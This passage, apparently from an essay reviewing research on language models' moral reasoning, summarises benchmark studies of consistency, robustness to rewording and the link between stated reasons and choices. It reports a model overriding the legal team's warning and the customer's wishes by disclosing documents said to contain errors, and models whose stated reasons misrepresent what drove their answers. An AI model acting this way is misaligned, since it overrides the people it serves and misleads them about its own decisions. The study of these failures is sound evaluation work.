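The first experiment used cases from published research. Four of the models beat people at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse than people on any of the five tasks. For the second experiment, the researchers took cases from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. No model beat people at identifying the relevant features in these cases, and three did worse. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons for the features they had listed and at drawing conclusions.

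The differences were real but fairly small. The researchers gave each model a score β, with people at zero, so that judges prefer the model's answer to a person's with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features in the first experiment, so judges preferred its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 in the second, which corresponds to about 41%. The people had an advantage, because the researchers used only the best human answer to each case.

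These results suggest that the models were weaker at moral sensitivity than at reasoning about features they had identified. But the models could not have memorised the second set of cases, the wording gave fewer hints, and there was more irrelevant detail. Any of these differences from the first set might explain the decline, and a developer would want to know which. The six models are also old, and newer ones may well do better.

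### Two scores for the same models

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judges' general impressions with checklists. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with about 23 criteria per dilemma, each weighted by importance. Some criteria described faults, such as giving harmful advice, and had negative weights. Another language model then checked which criteria a response met.

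The team applied the checklists to the reasoning that models write before answering, as well as to their final answers. On average, the reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal recommendations but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, GPT-5-mini's reasoning included the point that players who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not.

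Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that such scores understated what models know. They gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria for a case, then checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list. The same models did much better on this task than they had when writing ordinary answers:

| Model | Score for its answers | Score for its list of criteria |
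|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

One reason for the gap is that a list can include every consideration, while a good answer has to choose among them. Someone advising a friend would not normally mention 23 considerations. The lists were also graded more leniently, since a list only had to contain the same underlying point as an expert's criterion, while an answer had to meet the criterion as worded.

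That wording was often demanding. Some criteria combined two requirements, and others required the answer to do something "honestly". Zhu and Lazar matched experts' criteria with model-written ones that made much the same point, and checked both against the same answers. The answers met the experts' versions 81.4% of the time and the models' versions 89.4%. They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that it judged too specific by MoReBench's own rules. This raised the average score for ordinary answers from 70.9% to 89.3%.

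The lower scores measure how much of a demanding checklist a model covers when it hasn't been asked for a complete answer, while the higher scores measure how many of the experts' points it can list when asked to. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are significantly better at moral reasoning than people had believed.

The results for small models make this conclusion less secure. Llama 3.2 3B covered nearly as many of the experts' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the rewritten criteria, a Gemma model with four billion parameters scored 89.0% for its answers, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9%. Models may learn moral considerations so easily from text that even small ones know most of them, or the matching may be so loose that almost any sensible list would do well. One way to find out would be to score a list written for a different dilemma. If criteria about chess tutors covered 60% of the points about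 a hospital, a score of 89% would be much less impressive.

Points found only in the models' lists also outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, each side had about 900 points that the other lacked.

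### The same case in other words

A model that can list the right considerations may not base its verdict on them. Researchers can test this by keeping the considerations fixed, changing something irrelevant, and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' responses could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

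*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant with a growing chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but an engineer wants it to enter a code that would trigger an immediate intervention. In another, the model must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks how it uses personal data, and the model can answer directly or just link to the privacy policy.

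Both options in each job were defensible, so the researchers did not mark either as correct. They set four conditions that any coherent way of deciding should meet:

- *Verdict stability.* Rewording the case without changing any morally relevant fact should not change how often the model acts.
- *Monotonicity.* As one relevant quantity increases, such as the harm from the leak, the rate of acting should stay level or move in one direction.
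- *Decisiveness.* The model should not act in about half of identical runs and hold back in the rest.
- *Pareto viability.* When added facts make one option better for everyone involved, and the authorities permit it, the model should choose that option.

The researchers wrote five versions of each case in different words, at five levels of severity. To measure stability, they compared how often a model acted under each wording. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the formula is

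*S* = 1 − √(average variance between wordings / 0.30)

where 0.30 is the largest variance that five such rates can have. Suppose that at every level of severity, a model enters the code in 90% of runs under four of the wordings and in 40% under the fifth. The variance is 0.05, so *S* is about 0.6. If the model always entered the code under two wordings and never under the other three, *S* would be zero.

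Nine models went through 10,500 trials each. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points at a single level of severity. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs, and success in one job did not predict success in another. On a combined score for the conditions, with a maximum of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the privacy question.

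The models did respond to the stakes. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the plan added a trivial fee, but in only 2% when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. The model's choices depended on a morally relevant fact, though they could also depend heavily on wording.

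A system could meet these conditions without understanding anything. Several models did well on the leak partly because they made the same choice however serious the leak became, and Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00. The robot that reported every fall would also satisfy the first three conditions. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe the conditions as a minimum for alignment, not a target. They also warn that training models to score well could make them rigid.

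Failing the conditions also does not prove that a model understands nothing. When the reasons on each side are nearly equal, a tiny influence can tip the decision, so a 99-point swing does not mean that the model gave the wording as much weight as the harm. Decisiveness is an especially doubtful requirement in such cases, because someone who, like Samir, cannot tell which reasons are stronger might reasonably toss a coin.

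The versions with an obvious answer avoid this difficulty. In the privacy job, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in essentially all of them, although it was unstable and indecisive when the answer was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the information in the unclear versions, but got only about 70% of the obvious ones right. It seemed to miss the purpose of honesty in some runs, where it insisted on giving details from internal documents after the legal team had warned it that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link.

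### Whether verdicts fit together

Someone who thinks wounding a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend is worse than defacing a shrine, should also think wounding a stranger is worse than defacing a shrine. Judgements that fit together this way are called transitive. If they instead thought defacing a shrine was worse than wounding a stranger, their three judgements could not all come from one ranking of how wrong the acts are.

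*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rankings in five models. The researchers prepared six sets of short descriptions of acts, ranging from the most severe to the least. Each set had seven acts, one for each moral principle violated, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing. The model had to name the worse act in each of the 21 possible pairs, and every pair was presented in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers didn't need to repeat the questions because they could read the probability the model gave each answer.

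When the researchers took the more probable answer as the model's choice, 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets. Only eight of the 60 sets fitted a ranking when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every choice. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the swap almost reversed Grok's ranking, moving physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

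Wasson and colleagues consider this structure partial and unstable, but it is far from random. If a model had chosen at random in each of the 21 pairs, the probability of its choices fitting a single ranking would have been 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%. The models' choices fitted one 60% of the time. The structure may not be moral, however, because the choices of a model that ranked acts by how violent the words sounded would also fit a single ranking. Some of the choices may also have been easy, because the acts within a set were not equally severe.

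Averaging made the models look much more stable than they were. When the researchers averaged each model's choices across its 12 sets, four of the five appeared to rank the wrongs clearly, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two wrongs at the top and bottom. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. A survey that reports only averages could therefore attribute to a model values that it never showed in any single set of choices.

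The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that can reason first. Coherence may also depend on the subject, as it did in the tests by Lazar's group.

### Whether stated reasons drive choices

A model could be consistent and still give reasons that have nothing to do with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons with choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. A language model sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

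The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that alignment training has taught models to sound morally mature without the development that maturity normally involves. The comparison is weak evidence of this, because models do not grow up as people do, and there is no obvious reason why a model must reason like an average adult before it can reason from principles.

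They also found that each model's responses stayed at much the same stage across all six dilemmas, and they argue that a system which responds identically to different problems is not reasoning about them. But responses at the same stage can differ greatly in content, and a person who carefully applied the same principles to every dilemma would show the same pattern.

The comparison of reasons with choices is more relevant here. The two mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from zero to one. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage. The gap was smallest in large models trained for reasoning. Classifying choices by stage is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons. Someone at any stage might conclude that the man should or shouldn't steal the drug.

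Even a perfect match between a model's reasons and its choice would not show that the reasons produced the choice, because the model could choose first and then find reasons to fit. Kasat and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what caused their answers.

A more direct test would change the facts that a model cites as reasons. Suppose a model says that it won't ring the woman's children because she is lucid and has refused. Researchers could rewrite the case so that she is confused and change nothing else. If the model still didn't ring them, her lucidity probably wasn't necessary for its decision. Either reason might have been enough by itself, so the researchers would also have to remove the refusal, first alone and then together with her lucidity.

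### Which abilities the tests reach

Hills's definition of moral understanding consists of six abilities, and each of these tests comes closest to one of them:

| Test | Closest ability | How a model might pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings (Aharoni and colleagues) | Supplying the reason for a verdict | Adapting a familiar explanation |
| Sperm donation (the *Nature* paper) | Drawing the verdict in a similar case | Having met the case in training |
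| Cases with irrelevant detail (Kilov and colleagues) | Supplying the reason in a similar case | Listing so many features that the right ones are among them |
| Expert checklists (Chiu and colleagues) | Explaining in its own words | Mentioning considerations that do not affect its conclusion |
| Writing the criteria (Zhu and Lazar) | Supplying the reason in a similar case | Writing criteria that would fit almost any dilemma |
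| Reworded jobs (Libert and colleagues) | Drawing the verdict in a similar case | Following a fixed habit |
| Ranking wrongs (Wasson and colleagues) | Drawing the verdict in a similar case | Ranking by something other than wrongness |
| Reasons and choices (Kasat and colleagues) | Drawing the verdict from the reason | Choosing first and finding reasons to fit |

None of them tests whether a model can follow someone else's explanation, the ability that matters most to the teachability claim. Researchers could test this by waiting until a model makes a moral mistake, then telling one copy only that it was wrong and another copy why. They would then give both copies new cases to which the same reason applied. If the copy that received the explanation did better, even on cases that looked nothing like the original, it would have used the explanation rather than merely accepted it.

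The results so far suggest that models are better at producing reasons than at reaching verdicts that depend on them. By Hills's definition, such a model would have at most partial understanding.

### Whether people would pass

People might not do very well on these tests either. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, judges rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. This may mean that the philosophers had no special skill with everyday cases, or that the judges could not recognise it.

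MoReBench also includes a small human comparison. Experts wrote careful answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and the best sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55. The published formula runs from −1 to 1, which would mean these experts satisfied about 77% of the criteria by weight, but the text describes a scale that starts at zero, which would make it little more than half. On either reading, the experts scored well below the maximum, so a model's score of 70% is not obviously poor.

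The evidence on human consistency is mixed. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral choices proved transitive once the analysis allowed for some variation, and studies in which people's moral judgements shifted with the wording of a question or the order of the scenarios. Nobody has settled whether these effects are larger in models.

Repeated trials may also be unfair to models. A person who answered the same question a hundred times would remember the earlier answers and probably stick to them, but a model starts afresh on each run. A better human comparison might be to give each wording to a different group of people and measure how much their verdicts differ. This defence doesn't help a developer much, though, because care robots running the same model in a thousand homes would also start afresh in each one.

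If people can understand morality even though the order of two questions sometimes sways them, a model's instability doesn't by itself prove that it understands nothing. But the degree of instability still matters. We would have little confidence in someone who went from almost never acting on a report of a chemical leak to almost always acting on it when the report was paraphrased.

### Uneven understanding or none

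Libert and colleagues think their data fit two explanations of the instability. A model may have a coherent way of reaching verdicts, but surface details of the prompt interfere with it. Or it may have no coherent way of reaching them, because predicting the next token inherently makes its verdicts depend on wording. In the first case, better training could reduce the interference. In the second, they think training on outputs could not solve the problem, and developers would have to rely on restricting and monitoring the system.

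The telephone analogy seems to fit the monotonicity results better. If the verdicts depended only on wording, it would be surprising for them to follow the stakes so regularly once the researchers averaged across wordings. But averages can mislead, since Wasson and colleagues found orderly averages where the individual sets were disorderly. The large differences between jobs also suggest that the model's judgment is uneven, rather than a single sound policy with random errors. A model may handle questions of physical danger well and questions of privacy badly, much as Peter could recognise blatant sexism but not subtle remarks.

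If a model understands morality unevenly, rewording a question should not change its response when the correct answer is obvious and the subject familiar, but should sometimes change it when the reasons are closely balanced or the subject is unfamiliar. If the model has no understanding, rewording could change its response to any question. Libert and colleagues have some of the data needed to check this, because they also reworded the versions with obvious answers. But they pooled those results into one score for each job, which does not show whether a model's mistakes clustered under particular wordings.

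Good results in one job did not predict good results in another, so under either explanation, a developer choosing a model for the care robot would have to test the model on falls, refusals and anxious families, wording each situation in many different ways. She would have to test it again whenever its duties changed.
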